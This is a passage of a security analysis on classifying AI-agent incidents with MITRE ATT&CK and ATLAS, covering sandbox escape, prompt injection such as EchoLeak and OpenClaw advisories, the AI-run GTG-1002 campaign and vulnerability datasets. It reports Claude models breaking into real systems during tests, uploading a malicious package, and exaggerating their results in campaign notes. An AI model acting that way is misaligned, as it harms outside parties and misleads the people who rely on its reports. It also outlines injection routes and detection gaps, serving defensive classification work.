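The same reasoning applies to test environments, where people often use "sandbox" to mean the whole environment, including its simulated network. If someone leaves a real internet connection open and the model uses it, as happened in several AI laboratories' tests in 2026, the model has gone beyond the intended limits of the test, but it may never have left its container. The technique depends on what the model did at the other end of the connection. Breaking in through a flaw in a website is Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), and logging in with stolen credentials is Valid Accounts (T1078). If the model moved to another machine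 on the same internal network, the tactic is Lateral Movement, which MITRE treats as a separate action that an attacker may take after an escape.

Whether a finding counts as Escape to Host affects how to fix it. MITRE's five mitigations for T1611 include restricting system calls, using read-only containers, not running containers as root and installing security updates. A container with all of these can still send a company's source code to an approved website. Preventing that takes a narrower rule about destinations, or no network access at all. ATLAS addresses both problems in one mitigation, Segmentation of AI Agent Components (AML.M0032). MITRE recommends there that network access and resources be limited, and that the container or virtual machine be built from a clean image before each run.

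An allowed connection can still be part of an escape if it leads back to the host. Examples include connections to Docker's control socket and to a management service on the host that starts programs on request. The analyst therefore has to determine where the attacker ended up.

People also confuse Escape to Host with Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion (T1497, or AML.T0097 in ATLAS) because the names are similar. Sandbox Evasion covers malware that checks whether it is running in an analyst's test environment and hides its behaviour if so. The malware doesn't have to leave that environment.

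### Evidence of an escape

For the conventional forms of T1611, MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Escape to Host* (2025) recommends looking for containers that start with extra privileges or mounted host folders, and for unusual system calls from inside a container. Either sign is much stronger evidence if a new process then appears on the host outside the container. The strategy gives 60 seconds as an example of the window between the suspicious system calls and the host activity. It leaves each organisation to list the host folders its containers may mount, which matters for coding agents because mounting a project folder is routine.

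These signals will probably miss the changed setting. The harness itself starts the process on the host, so there is no suspicious new container and no strange system call from inside a container. If the harness normally runs some commands on the host, the process looks ordinary too. The best evidence is the harness's log of settings changes, together with the first command that ran on the host after the change. The log has to include the old value of the execution setting, because without it an analyst can't tell an escape from an agent that never had a sandbox.

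## Which agent risks have no technique in ATT&CK?

ATT&CK still seems to have no technique for an AI that plans and runs an attack by itself, or for damage an agent causes without an attacker. It also had none for prompt injection until October 2026, when version 20 added two. Researchers still disagree about whether a technique is enough or whether manipulating what a model reads needs its own stage.

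### Manipulation of what the model reads

Suwansathit and colleagues describe an attack on a personal agent as a chain of six stages. Five are the ATT&CK tactics Initial Access, Execution, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation and Impact. They add a new stage, Context Manipulation, between Initial Access and Execution. The context is everything the model processes during a session, including the system prompt, skill files, earlier messages and tool output. The attacker corrupts it so that the model itself generates the actions the attacker wants.

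The researchers argue that every system with a language model between its input and its actions has this stage, and that permission rules can't address it because they apply later. A disguised command evades the command check, and a malicious skill gets in because the harness treats it as trusted. An injection acts earlier than both by changing the model's goal.

The claim that an injected model may use a tool the policy would otherwise have denied is too strong, because a harness that blocks a tool call will block it regardless of what prompted it. The argument does hold for tools the policy allows, which for a coding agent usually include a shell.

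Four OpenClaw advisories show how an outsider's text can reach the agent's context. The harness put details of Slack channels into the system prompt, copied headers from error logs word for word, displayed the names of linked resources as the agent's memory, and included folder names from the file system. In each case, the developers passed information to the agent without considering that it might be worded as an instruction.

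The rival view is that an injection is only a way of delivering an attack, much like a phishing email. An analyst who takes this view records how the text arrived and what the agent did, without recording the injection as a separate step. ATT&CK version 19 took roughly this approach. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's changelog, it added an entry on invisible Unicode characters that mentions prompt injections hidden in emails and documents, but only as an example of how such characters support other techniques. The same version added Social Engineering (T1684), which includes influencing users to carry out an attacker's instructions and would fairly describe prompt injection if "users" were replaced with "agents".

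EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good test of the two views. The attacker sends a crafted email, and the victim doesn't have to click anything. cyberwarrior76 explains in *THE INVISIBLE COMMAND* that the victim only has to ask Copilot a routine question later for data to leave the company. An analyst who treats the injection as mere delivery can record the email and the theft, but Phishing fits badly because the attacker didn't deceive a person. The record would also omit that Copilot followed instructions in someone's mail, which is the step a defender most needs to know about.

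The views differ most when the injection does not lead to a command:

| Result of the injected text | Injection as delivery only | ATT&CK 20 | Texas A&M stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs a shell command | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and T1059 | Context Manipulation, then Execution |
| The agent gives its user a false summary | Perhaps Data Manipulation (T1565) | T1698 and perhaps T1565 | Context Manipulation, then perhaps Impact |
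| The text sits in the agent's memory and has had no effect yet | Nothing | T1698, under Execution | Context Manipulation |

The last row is the best evidence for a separate stage. An attacker who plants text in an agent's memory has achieved something, and a defender can find and delete that text, but no code has run, so Execution fits badly. It fits false summaries badly for the same reason. MITRE's *Indirect* entry in ATLAS allows for false summaries because it includes injections that target the system's unwitting user instead of gaining a foothold.

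Manipulating a model's context can count as a goal even if nobody does it for its own sake. Few attackers want Initial Access for its own sake either, and ATT&CK treats that as a tactic. A better objection to the proposed stage is that it combines different problems. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is data such as web pages, emails and tool results. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as information. A direct injection puts the attacker's text in u, and an indirect one puts it in d.

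The Slack advisory fits neither definition exactly, because OpenClaw put the outsider's text in s. This gave the text an authority it should never have had, and the developers could fix that by moving it to d. A malicious instruction in a retrieved email is already in d, but the model may still obey it, and no change to the harness's labels will reliably prevent that. Context Manipulation and T1698 each cover both problems, so an analyst should record where in the input the text ended up.

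ATT&CK's two techniques, T1698 and T1699, also record only whether an injection was delivered directly or indirectly. Damianakis and Psounis separate delivery from the attacker's request and from construction, which is how the text gets the model to comply, for example by imitating a system message or inventing a reason for the request. They collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and classified thousands of them by construction. Attacks usually combined several construction techniques, though these came from only a few underlying mechanisms. Because ATT&CK doesn't record construction or request, two findings with the same label may need quite different defences.

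Attacks on the context also often begin with an ordinary flaw. OpenClaw's connection to the chat service Nextcloud Talk checked senders against a list of approved people, but accepted a match on the display name, which users can change. Anyone who renamed themselves "alice" could message the agent as Alice. Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 such flaws across OpenClaw's messaging connections. A conventional repair, checking the permanent user ID instead, fixes them.

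Only 11 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories (2.3%) were classified under the context window itself. This share is a poor measure of the danger, because advisories cover flaws that developers can fix in the product, and a model's tendency to follow instructions in untrusted text is usually not such a flaw. But it does show that most reported flaws in this agent were in conventional parts of the harness, for which ATT&CK already had techniques.

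There is a strong case for giving prompt injection its own name, and ATT&CK version 20 has largely settled the matter. The case for adding a separate stage is weaker because, although it would suit memory poisoning and false summaries better than Execution does, an analyst can record both with T1698 and note that nothing has run.

### Attacks that an AI plans and runs

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic name three behaviours that had no identifier in version 18 of ATT&CK: autonomous orchestration of an attack's stages, real-time decisions about where to go next, and AI-directed execution without human intervention. Rees and 三村 name additions in version 20, but none of these covers the three behaviours.

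Guru and colleagues' main example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which Claude Code also decided what to do next and what data to collect. ATT&CK has a technique for each action, such as logging in to machines over SSH (T1021.004), exploiting remote services (T1210) and archiving collected data (T1560). The campaign used 30 techniques, a similar number to many accounts that Anthropic considered medium-risk, but Anthropic gave it the maximum risk score. Guru and colleagues conclude that the danger lay in how the AI linked the techniques, which a list of techniques can't show.

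The score is weaker support for this than it looks, because one of its three components is the model's contribution to the requested harm. An operation that a model mostly ran would therefore score highly almost by definition. The example is convincing without the score, because a list of 30 techniques doesn't show whether a team of people or one agent carried them out.

ATT&CK was arguably never meant to show whether a person, a script or a model is behind an attack. It records what intruders do, and a login with a stolen password is the same login in all three cases. It leaves the same evidence in the same log, and the same measures prevent it. Anthropic could see that Claude made the decisions because it had the account's records. The victim saw only the commands, and it would be hard to build a detection for a technique that victims can't observe.

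ATT&CK doesn't follow this principle strictly. Automated Exfiltration (T1020) is a technique largely because the theft is automated. Victims also can't observe much of Reconnaissance and Resource Development, because an attacker can research a target or write malware without touching the target's network. So neither automation nor invisibility to the victim prevents a behaviour from being a technique.

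Orchestration fits poorly as a technique because it describes a whole operation. A technique is something an attacker does during an attack, such as dumping passwords. Orchestration is the way those actions fit together, and listing it as a thirty-first technique beside the other 30 would give defenders little help in deciding where or when to stop it. ATT&CK's campaign entries are a better place for it because they already describe complete operations. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also has a format, Attack Flow, for recording how techniques follow one another. For each transition, an analyst could add whether a person, a fixed script or a model chose the next action, and the evidence for that.

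This would help defenders mainly because of speed. A response plan that assumes hours between a first login and data theft may fail against an agent that needs minutes. In *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, Beckwith (2026) argues that AI attacks call for detection based on behaviour, beyond traditional indicators such as known malicious files. For example, defenders could look for a rapid sequence of individually ordinary actions without knowing who or what is behind it. Anthropic is developing its own signals for autonomous multi-step execution and for AI decisions about the next move, but it can apply them to conversations that a victim never sees.

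The same question arises when an attacker hijacks somebody else's agent. An injection may specify only a goal, such as finding credentials and sending them out, and leave the method to the agent. If the agent searches configuration files, the finding maps to Unsecured Credentials (T1552), although the attacker may never have thought of looking there. In another run, the same injection might lead the agent to search the team's messages. Because a mapping of one run shows only one example of what the injection can do, an analyst should record the attacker's instruction as well as the agent's choices.

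### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

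Existing ATT&CK techniques can describe many of the actions in such an incident. Uploading a malicious package fits Stage Capabilities: Upload Malware (T1608.001). If other people install the package because they trust the repository, Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) may also fit. The break-in maps to T1190 or T1078, depending on how the model got in. These labels help the owner of the affected system, who has to find the same traces and close the same security gaps as after a criminal intrusion.

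The tactic is harder to assign because it is supposed to give an adversary's goal. All 16 tactic descriptions in MITRE's July 2026 ATLAS data begin with "The adversary", and ATT&CK describes its tactics in the same way. In a test that goes wrong, it isn't clear who the adversary would be. The testers wanted a simulated break-in and had nothing against the company that the model entered. The model's actions were aimed at getting in, so Initial Access describes its immediate goal fairly well. But ATT&CK lists Upload Malware under Resource Development, which implies preparation for an operation against a real target, while the model was preparing for an exercise.

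ATT&CK fits worse when the agent wasn't doing security work. Suppose an agent told to tidy a server deletes the customer database. Data Destruction (T1485) describes the result, but its tactic, Impact, concerns adversaries who want to disrupt or destroy. The headline of the Help Net Security article on Mandiant's tests refers to a runaway agent that generated a $50,000 cloud bill. If no attacker caused such a bill, labeling it Resource Hijacking (T1496) would describe the symptom but send investigators looking for one.

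Recording a wrong tactic adds accidents to the company's count of attacks and encourages measures against intruders when the remedy may be a spending limit, a narrower permission or a test network without an internet connection. A better record would list the technique, marked as a resemblance, with "no adversary identified" in place of the tactic. It would also include the task the operator gave the agent and the condition that let the action reach a real system.

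The victim usually can't do this at first. A company that finds an unknown program in its systems should assume it is an attack and map it that way, including the tactics. If an AI laboratory later explains what happened, the company can keep the techniques and correct the tactics. The explanation may take a while to arrive, as it did for the companies whose systems Gemini entered.

These incidents are also unlikely to get their own entries in the public catalogues. MITRE wants evidence of real adversaries before it adds a technique to ATT&CK, and these incidents did real damage without involving an adversary. A misconfigured test environment that a laboratory built for itself does not qualify for a CVE identifier, because it was never a public product.

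The October 2026 document from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA has a more suitable starting point, because it covers incidents that happen during an agent's training or evaluation. Anthropic's four cases fall within that scope even if no one names an attacker. Prompt injection against a company's deployed agent differs because it involves an attacker and happens in normal use. The scope alone doesn't settle how to treat an injection during an evaluation, such as when a model under test reads a malicious page on the real internet. An analyst should record that injection because there is an adversary, even if the adversary never intended to reach a laboratory.

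OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is a useful cross-reference because it lists risks instead of attackers' goals. Rogue Agents (ASI10) covers agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope, and Cascading Failures (ASI08) covers faults that spread from one agent or system to others. The list also includes Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) and Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06), which overlap with prompt injection. It can't replace an ATT&CK mapping, because a category such as Rogue Agents doesn't identify what the agent did. Labelling a finding "ASI10, with actions resembling T1190" gives readers more information than either label alone.

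### What MITRE has added

MITRE has added AI entries to both catalogues since October 2025, some about attacks on AI systems and others about attackers' use of AI.

| Release | Main additions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, October 2025 | Discover AI Agent Configuration, Data from AI Services, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, triggered prompt injection, and entries for stealing credentials | Attacks on agents |
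| ATT&CK 19, April 2026 | Query Public AI Services (T1682), Generate Content (T1683) | Attackers' use of AI |
| ATT&CK 20, October 2026 | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), and a technique for data theft through AI agents | Mainly attacks on AI systems |

The October 2025 release of MITRE ATLAS was the first with techniques made for agents, according to Zenity, a security company that contributed to it and sells products for protecting agents. ATLAS's list of changes includes Discover AI Agent Configuration, which has separate sub-techniques for finding out what an agent knows, which tools it has and what triggers it. The list also shows that AI Agent Tool Invocation was previously called LLM Plugin Compromise. MITRE added the Lateral Movement tactic to ATLAS in October 2025 as well. Later additions include Escape to Host, added in January 2026.

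The two ATT&CK 19 techniques don't cover attacks on a company's agent or intrusions conducted by an agent, though they are easy to misread as techniques against AI. Query Public AI Services, under Reconnaissance, covers an attacker who asks a chatbot to research a target, for example to find out who works at a company and what technology it uses. Generate Content, under Resource Development, covers material such as fake personas, phishing text and cloned voices, whether the attacker makes it with AI, writes it by hand or buys it. It excludes malicious code, which belongs under Develop Capabilities.

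Version 20 of ATT&CK is the first to list attacks on models directly, and it adds a technique for stealing data through agents, a year after ATLAS got one. Analysts should look for the new techniques by name because older lookup tables won't contain them. The July 2026 ATLAS data can't link to them either, because MITRE released it before version 20. Automatic translation of ATLAS's prompt injection entry will therefore return no ATT&CK equivalent until someone updates the link. 三村 also reports a new entry in version 20 that doesn't concern AI, for the theft of app-specific passwords, which attackers use to get around multi-factor authentication.

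### Three possible remedies

MITRE could extend ATT&CK further, security teams could use ATLAS beside it, or researchers could write a new attack sequence for agents. None of these options would cover all the risks missing from ATT&CK.

| Remedy | Prompt injection | Orchestration by an AI | Harm without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend ATT&CK | Covered since version 20 | Could go in campaign entries | Would need a new meaning of "tactic" |
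| Use ATLAS beside ATT&CK | Covered in more detail | Mostly out of scope if the target has no AI | Not covered, since its tactics also assume an adversary |
| Write a new attack sequence | Covered as a stage | Not covered by the two sequences below | Not covered |

**Extending ATT&CK** reaches the most people, because security teams already have tools, reports and detection rules built on it. Anthropic is in talks with MITRE about how ATT&CK could cover the behaviours it observed. But extending ATT&CK is slow. Damianakis and Psounis note that OWASP has ranked prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models since 2023, and that MITRE named it in ATT&CK three years later. This is partly because MITRE requires evidence of real attacks, which keeps speculation out. Such evidence has since accumulated. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that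 found more than 12,000 injections, and report that Google measured a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026.

ATLAS changes faster than ATT&CK and accepts demonstrations as evidence. Cunningham (2026), who manages research at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists faster incident reporting and practical emulation of attacks among the ways to prepare defenders for attacks on AI. ATLAS also separates things that ATT&CK combines, such as the different places where an agent's credentials can be found. However, using both means working with two sets of identifiers that are only partly linked. This is probably worthwhile for a team with many agents, but a team with one chatbot and no attached tools may need little more than T1698 and T1699.

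**A new attack sequence** can show more clearly than a catalogue where defences belong. Suwansathit and colleagues use a table to map their six stages against ten places where an attacker can interact with OpenClaw. Context Manipulation is possible at five of the ten, including the messaging connections, the skills and the link to the model's provider. Communication between agents is exposed at all six stages, although only one advisory concerned it. Designers of agent systems can use such a table to decide what to check before an incident.

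New sequences are inconsistent with each other, which is a serious weakness when they are used to record findings. The Promptware Kill Chain, which cyberwarrior76 summarises, has seven stages: Initial Access, Privilege Escalation, Reconnaissance, Persistence, Command and Control, Lateral Movement and Actions on Objective. It classifies prompt injection as Initial Access. Suwansathit and colleagues place it after Initial Access, and ATT&CK lists it under Execution. A team that combined reports written in all three systems would find the same attack under three headings.

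The Promptware chain also equates Privilege Escalation with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce something its safety training taught it to refuse. Many attacks on agents involve no jailbreak. Damianakis and Psounis point out that a jailbreak attacks the model's training, while an injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user. An agent that forwards a confidential email at a stranger's request is doing something it would routinely do for its owner, so the attacker may have no refusal to overcome and no new privilege to gain.

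The most practical way to record findings at present is to use ATT&CK for the actions, ATLAS where an agent's own parts matter, and plain words for what neither contains. The entry for the package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded would read "resembles T1608.001, ATT&CK v20; no adversary identified; the model chose the action during a test with an unintended internet connection". A new sequence is more useful earlier, when a team is still deciding what its agents may read and do.

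## What do large sets of mapped cases show?

In OpenClaw, the agent with the most published security data, the most common flaws are failures to check who is making a request and what they are allowed to do. Flaws in its sandbox are much rarer. These results come from two studies. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the product's security advisories by the part of the product at fault. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) sorts reports from users and developers by type of weakness. A third dataset, from Guru and colleagues at Anthropic, uses ATT&CK itself, but it covers people who used AI to attack others.

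| | Suwansathit and colleagues | Akhond and colleagues | Guru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | OpenClaw's security advisories | Reddit posts and GitHub issues about OpenClaw | Accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity |
| Period | 31 January to 15 April 2026 | January to July 2026 for the Reddit posts | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Size | 470 advisories | 342 reports with 521 weaknesses | 832 accounts with 13,873 observations |
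| Categories | Ten parts of the product and six attack stages | CWE | ATT&CK version 18 |

### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

The advisories came in three waves: 73 from a coordinated audit by mid-February, another 150 by the end of that month, and 247 in March and early April. Suwansathit and colleagues assigned each advisory to one of the ten attack surfaces in their matrix.

| Attack surface | Advisories | Share | Possible attack stages |
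|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% | Execution, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation |
| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% | Initial Access, Context Manipulation |
| Command policy | 77 | 16.4% | Privilege Escalation, Impact |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% | Execution, Privilege Escalation, Impact |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% | Privilege Escalation, Impact |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | Initial Access, Context Manipulation, Impact |
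| The model's context | 11 | 2.3% | Context Manipulation, Execution |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% | Impact |
| Link to the model's provider | 2 | 0.4% | Context Manipulation, Execution |
| Communication between agents | 1 | 0.2% | All six |

The gateway also has the largest number of serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high, together 45% of its advisories. At the container boundary, two are rated critical and 14 high, together 41%. A typical sandbox flaw is therefore about as serious as a typical gateway flaw, but there are only a third as many sandbox flaws.

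The message channels have so many flaws because OpenClaw connects to 15 messaging platforms and each connection had its own security checks. The researchers examined the 35 channel advisories known by February. Thirteen came from trusting a name that users can change, and ten came from failing to verify that a message came from the platform. In the other twelve, the connection leaked credentials or passed on injected text. On Telegram, an owner who approved "@alice" would also have approved whoever took over that username later. OpenClaw's tests did not catch this flaw because they were written with username matching as an intended feature.

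The table lists stages for each surface as a whole, and the matrix doesn't show how many advisories involve each stage. For example, the surfaces where Privilege Escalation is possible account for 307 of the 470 advisories, but many of those flaws may not raise anyone's privileges.

The matrix also differs from ATT&CK in that it doesn't mark the command policy for Execution, the tactic that contains Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), although bypassing the policy lets a forbidden command run. This choice is defensible, since the agent could already run some commands and the bypass extends that power. But a team that copied its tactics from the matrix would classify these bypasses differently from one that started with T1059. The matrix does match ATT&CK on the container boundary, which it puts under Privilege Escalation, as ATT&CK does with Escape to Host (T1611).

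### Weaknesses in posts and issues

Akhond and colleagues at York University studied the security problems that OpenClaw's users and developers report. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums and used two language models to pick out those about security. The models agreed on 1,218 posts, of which human reviewers kept 162. The researchers also reviewed 358 GitHub issues with a security label and kept 180. They assigned one or more CWE types to each post and issue they kept, which produced 521 labels across 59 types.

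| Category | Labels | Share | Typical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | An open gateway, or an agent with overly broad permissions |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files that the wrong people can see |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Untrusted text that influences the model or a tool |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | An unsafe skill, plugin or software dependency |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Credentials in plain text files |
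| Network | 22 | 4.2% | A service that is reachable from the public internet |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | A loop that uses up paid computing |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs or approvals |

The labelling seems careful. Two people reviewed each item independently and agreed exactly in 96.6% of cases, though this figure also includes decisions about which posts, issues and comments to keep. The reports are weaker evidence than advisories, because Akhond and colleagues treated them as accounts of concerns and did not test whether anyone could exploit the flaws.

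The totals also give extra weight to Reddit posts, which make up 47% of the reports but 63% of the labels. The 162 posts received 329 labels, about two each, while the 180 GitHub issues received 192, about one each. The shares in the table therefore lean towards what users noticed or worried about.

Some of these reports involve no attacker. One user connected OpenClaw to messaging accounts and found it sending messages without permission. Another woke to find that the agent had been stuck in a retry loop for six hours and used about two million tokens (the units of text that AI providers charge for). CWE can describe the missing limit in the second case, but no ATT&CK technique applies, because those describe what an adversary does.

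### Where the two OpenClaw studies agree

Both studies find that access control is OpenClaw's largest problem. The gateway and the message channels, which decide who may control or message the agent, account for 240 of the 470 advisories (51%). Access is also the largest category in the York study. Both groups of researchers blame a design in which parts of the product accept what other parts pass to them without checking it. The studies may share some evidence, since the same flaw can appear in an advisory and in a GitHub issue.

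The two studies' percentages are not comparable because the Texas A&M study groups flaws by where they occur, while the York study groups them by type of weakness. For example, a missing login check at the gateway is a gateway flaw in the Texas A&M table and an Access weakness in the York table. If the same check were missing in a browser tool, it would fall under tool dispatch in the first table but stay under Access in the second. The Texas A&M study also assigns each advisory only one surface, while a report in the York study can have several CWE types.

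Two category names are especially misleading:

- **Execution.** In the York study this mostly means unsafe skills and other software from untrusted sources. In the Texas A&M stages it means that a manipulated agent makes tool calls it would not otherwise make. In ATT&CK it means running the attacker's code. The 61 labels in the York category are therefore not 61 cases of T1059.
- **Injection.** The York category has 16.7% of the labels, while the model's context has only 2.3% of the advisories. But the York category includes ordinary failures to validate input, which are common in the GitHub issues. The Texas A&M study, for its part, counts some injected text under the message channels, where it entered. The sevenfold difference says little about how common prompt injection is.

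### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

For each account, Guru and colleagues summarised the observed activity, extracted the attacker behaviours from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. They found 482 different techniques and sub-techniques, covering all 14 tactics of version 18. There are about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 techniques, so they probably counted each technique once per account, however often the account used it.

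Most accounts used Claude for help with preparation and concealment. After Develop Capabilities (T1587), the most common techniques were Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027, 64.7% of accounts), Data from Local System (T1005, 55.9%) and Impair Defenses (T1562, 54.9%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network.

Most of the techniques were familiar. Guru and colleagues gave Verizon the first 11 months of data for its annual data breach report. TechTarget reports that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in Verizon's analysis involved uncommon techniques.

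**Container escape was rare.** Guru and colleagues list it among the techniques common in real attacks that appeared notably less often in their data. They don't give a count, but Escape to Host belongs only to the Privilege Escalation tactic, and all the techniques in that tactic together made up 2.4% of the observations (about 330).

**Local account use was more common among the highest-risk users.** The local form of Valid Accounts (T1078.003) and four other techniques, including password dumping (T1003) and remote services (T1021), were each three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. Without the underlying counts, the ratio doesn't show whether most high-risk accounts used T1078.003 or only a few did. The link also comes partly from the risk score itself, which counts the model's contribution to the harm.

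**The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk.** Its correlation with the risk score was r = 0.27, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. It was also a poor guide to skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. What people asked for was a better guide to risk. Those who used Claude to move through a network had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts.

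The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Requests for help inside networks became more common, which fits a real increase in risk. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

### GTG-1002

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its operators split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies.

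Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw, using stolen credentials and taking data out. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours logging in to a database, extracting accounts, creating a backdoor user and sorting the data by intelligence value. People spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal.

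The campaign received the maximum risk score and used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Several low-risk accounts used more techniques, so ranking the accounts by number of techniques would have put some low-risk users above the most dangerous group in the data.

The case also shows how much two mappings of one campaign can differ. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, made for ATT&CK version 19, has 26 entries, or 22 after merging sub-techniques into their parents. It doesn't include SSH (T1021.004), Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210) or Archive Collected Data (T1560), all of which Guru and colleagues name. Some differences are expected because MITRE cites the public report, while Anthropic had the account records.

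Of this report's three main techniques, MITRE lists only Valid Accounts, once as the parent technique and once as its Local Accounts sub-technique. The absence of Escape to Host is expected, because Anthropic describes no escape from a container. The absence of Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) is more surprising, because Claude ran commands throughout the campaign. MITRE may have left it out because the remote command tool Anthropic describes ran on the attackers' own testing machines.

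An agent's own records can also be inaccurate. Claude wrote detailed notes during the campaign, but it sometimes exaggerated and claimed to have credentials that didn't work. An analyst who relied on those notes could record a successful login that never happened.

### What is missing from the data

OpenClaw's reporting rules keep many injection problems out of its advisories. At version 2026.2.22, midway through the Texas A&M study period, its security policy listed prompt injection attacks as out of scope. Another version of the policy excludes them unless they also get past a permission rule, a login or the sandbox. Under either version, an email that persuades the agent to misuse a tool it is allowed to use would not qualify for an advisory. The 11 advisories about the model's context therefore undercount injection problems, and nobody can tell from the advisories by how much.

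Both versions also exclude exposure to the public internet and reports of attacks that require write access to the agent's trusted files, including its memory. The version with the narrower injection rule treats it as normal for plugins to read files or run commands on the host, because the user chose to trust them. Only 28 advisories cover plugins and skills, but *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of 1,184 malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry.

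Li and colleagues also sort OpenClaw's vulnerabilities into six categories and give severity ratings for all but two, prompt injection and malicious skills. They cite public trackers with just over 100 advisories by April 2026, far fewer than the 470 in the Texas A&M study, and note that sources use different counting rules.

**Other agents.** Both vulnerability studies cover only OpenClaw, whose unusual features shape the results. A coding agent with no messaging connections, for example, can't have flaws in them. If the message-channel advisories were excluded, the gateway would account for 34% of the remaining 351, the command policy for 22% and the container boundary for 11%. Those figures would still describe OpenClaw, which became famous before it had a mature process for handling security reports.

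The shares also depend on where researchers look for flaws. Between a February count of 190 advisories and the April count of 470, the number of command policy advisories rose from 46 to 77, but their share fell from 24.2% (the largest) to 16.4% (the third largest). The share fell because people were finding more flaws elsewhere, not because the policy had become safer.

The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned for cyber activity. Guru and colleagues chose them because they had enough detail to map. The sample leaves out attackers who weren't caught, including those who hid their purpose, asked for little or used another company's model. It also leaves out any steps that attackers carried out without Claude. Container escape may be rare in the sample because few attackers attempt it, because they don't need help with it, or because they get help elsewhere.

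Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) mentions container escape and prompt injection of OpenClaw deployments among the methods of opportunistic attackers. It also says that attackers of every type Anthropic investigated now work the way GTG-1002 did. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show that attackers use these methods, but not how often.

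### How far the three techniques go

None of the three datasets counts T1059, T1078 and T1611 in findings about agents directly. The nearest categories give a rough idea:

| Technique | OpenClaw advisories | York study | Anthropic's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | Mainly command policy (77) | No matching category | Not among the four most common techniques |
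| Valid Accounts (T1078) | Part of gateway (121) | Possible result of Secrets (35) and Exposure (96) | Local form three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts |
| Escape to Host (T1611) | Part of container boundary (39) | No matching category | Rare |

If an analyst assigned T1059 to every command policy advisory, T1078 to every gateway advisory and T1611 to every container advisory, the three techniques would cover 237 of the 470 advisories, or about half. Some of those matches would be wrong, because many gateway flaws don't involve a stolen credential, and the container group includes violations of folder limits and a remote desktop without a password. The count would also miss some matches, because flaws outside the command policy group can end in a command on the host. The OpenClaw token theft, for example, started in the gateway's web page and used all three techniques.

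Valid Accounts (T1078) is the easiest technique to overuse, because access failures are common and the name seems to fit them. Someone who renames themselves "alice" to get past OpenClaw's list of approved senders has not obtained a credential, and neither has someone who sends a message through a connection that never verifies its source. T1078 fits a smaller group of flaws, such as the Telegram connection that wrote its access token to a log, and even there it applies only once an attacker uses the token.

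Many of the other advisories involve none of the three. Of the 40 tool dispatch flaws known by February, eight let a file path lead outside the permitted folder and seven let someone exhaust the machine's resources. Exploiting these flaws doesn't require an interpreter, a stolen account or a container.

The three techniques are much better for describing what attackers do once they have some control over an agent than how they get that control. In OpenClaw, attackers often got it through a weak sender check, an open gateway or a malicious skill. Those findings need other labels, such as Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), User Execution (T1204) or one of the prompt injection techniques. Escape to Host should be the least common of the three, so if it appears in a large share of a team's agent reports, the analysts may be using "sandbox escape" too loosely.

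## Why is it hard to score an agent vulnerability with CVSS?

CVSS is hard to apply to agents because an analyst has to choose from a few fixed options for each metric, and more than one option is often defensible for an agent vulnerability. A fixed formula turns those choices into a score, so changing one can move the score by a point or more. For example, Microsoft scored EchoLeak, a flaw that let a crafted email make Copilot leak data, at 9.3, while NVD scored it at 7.5.

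### The base score in version 3.1

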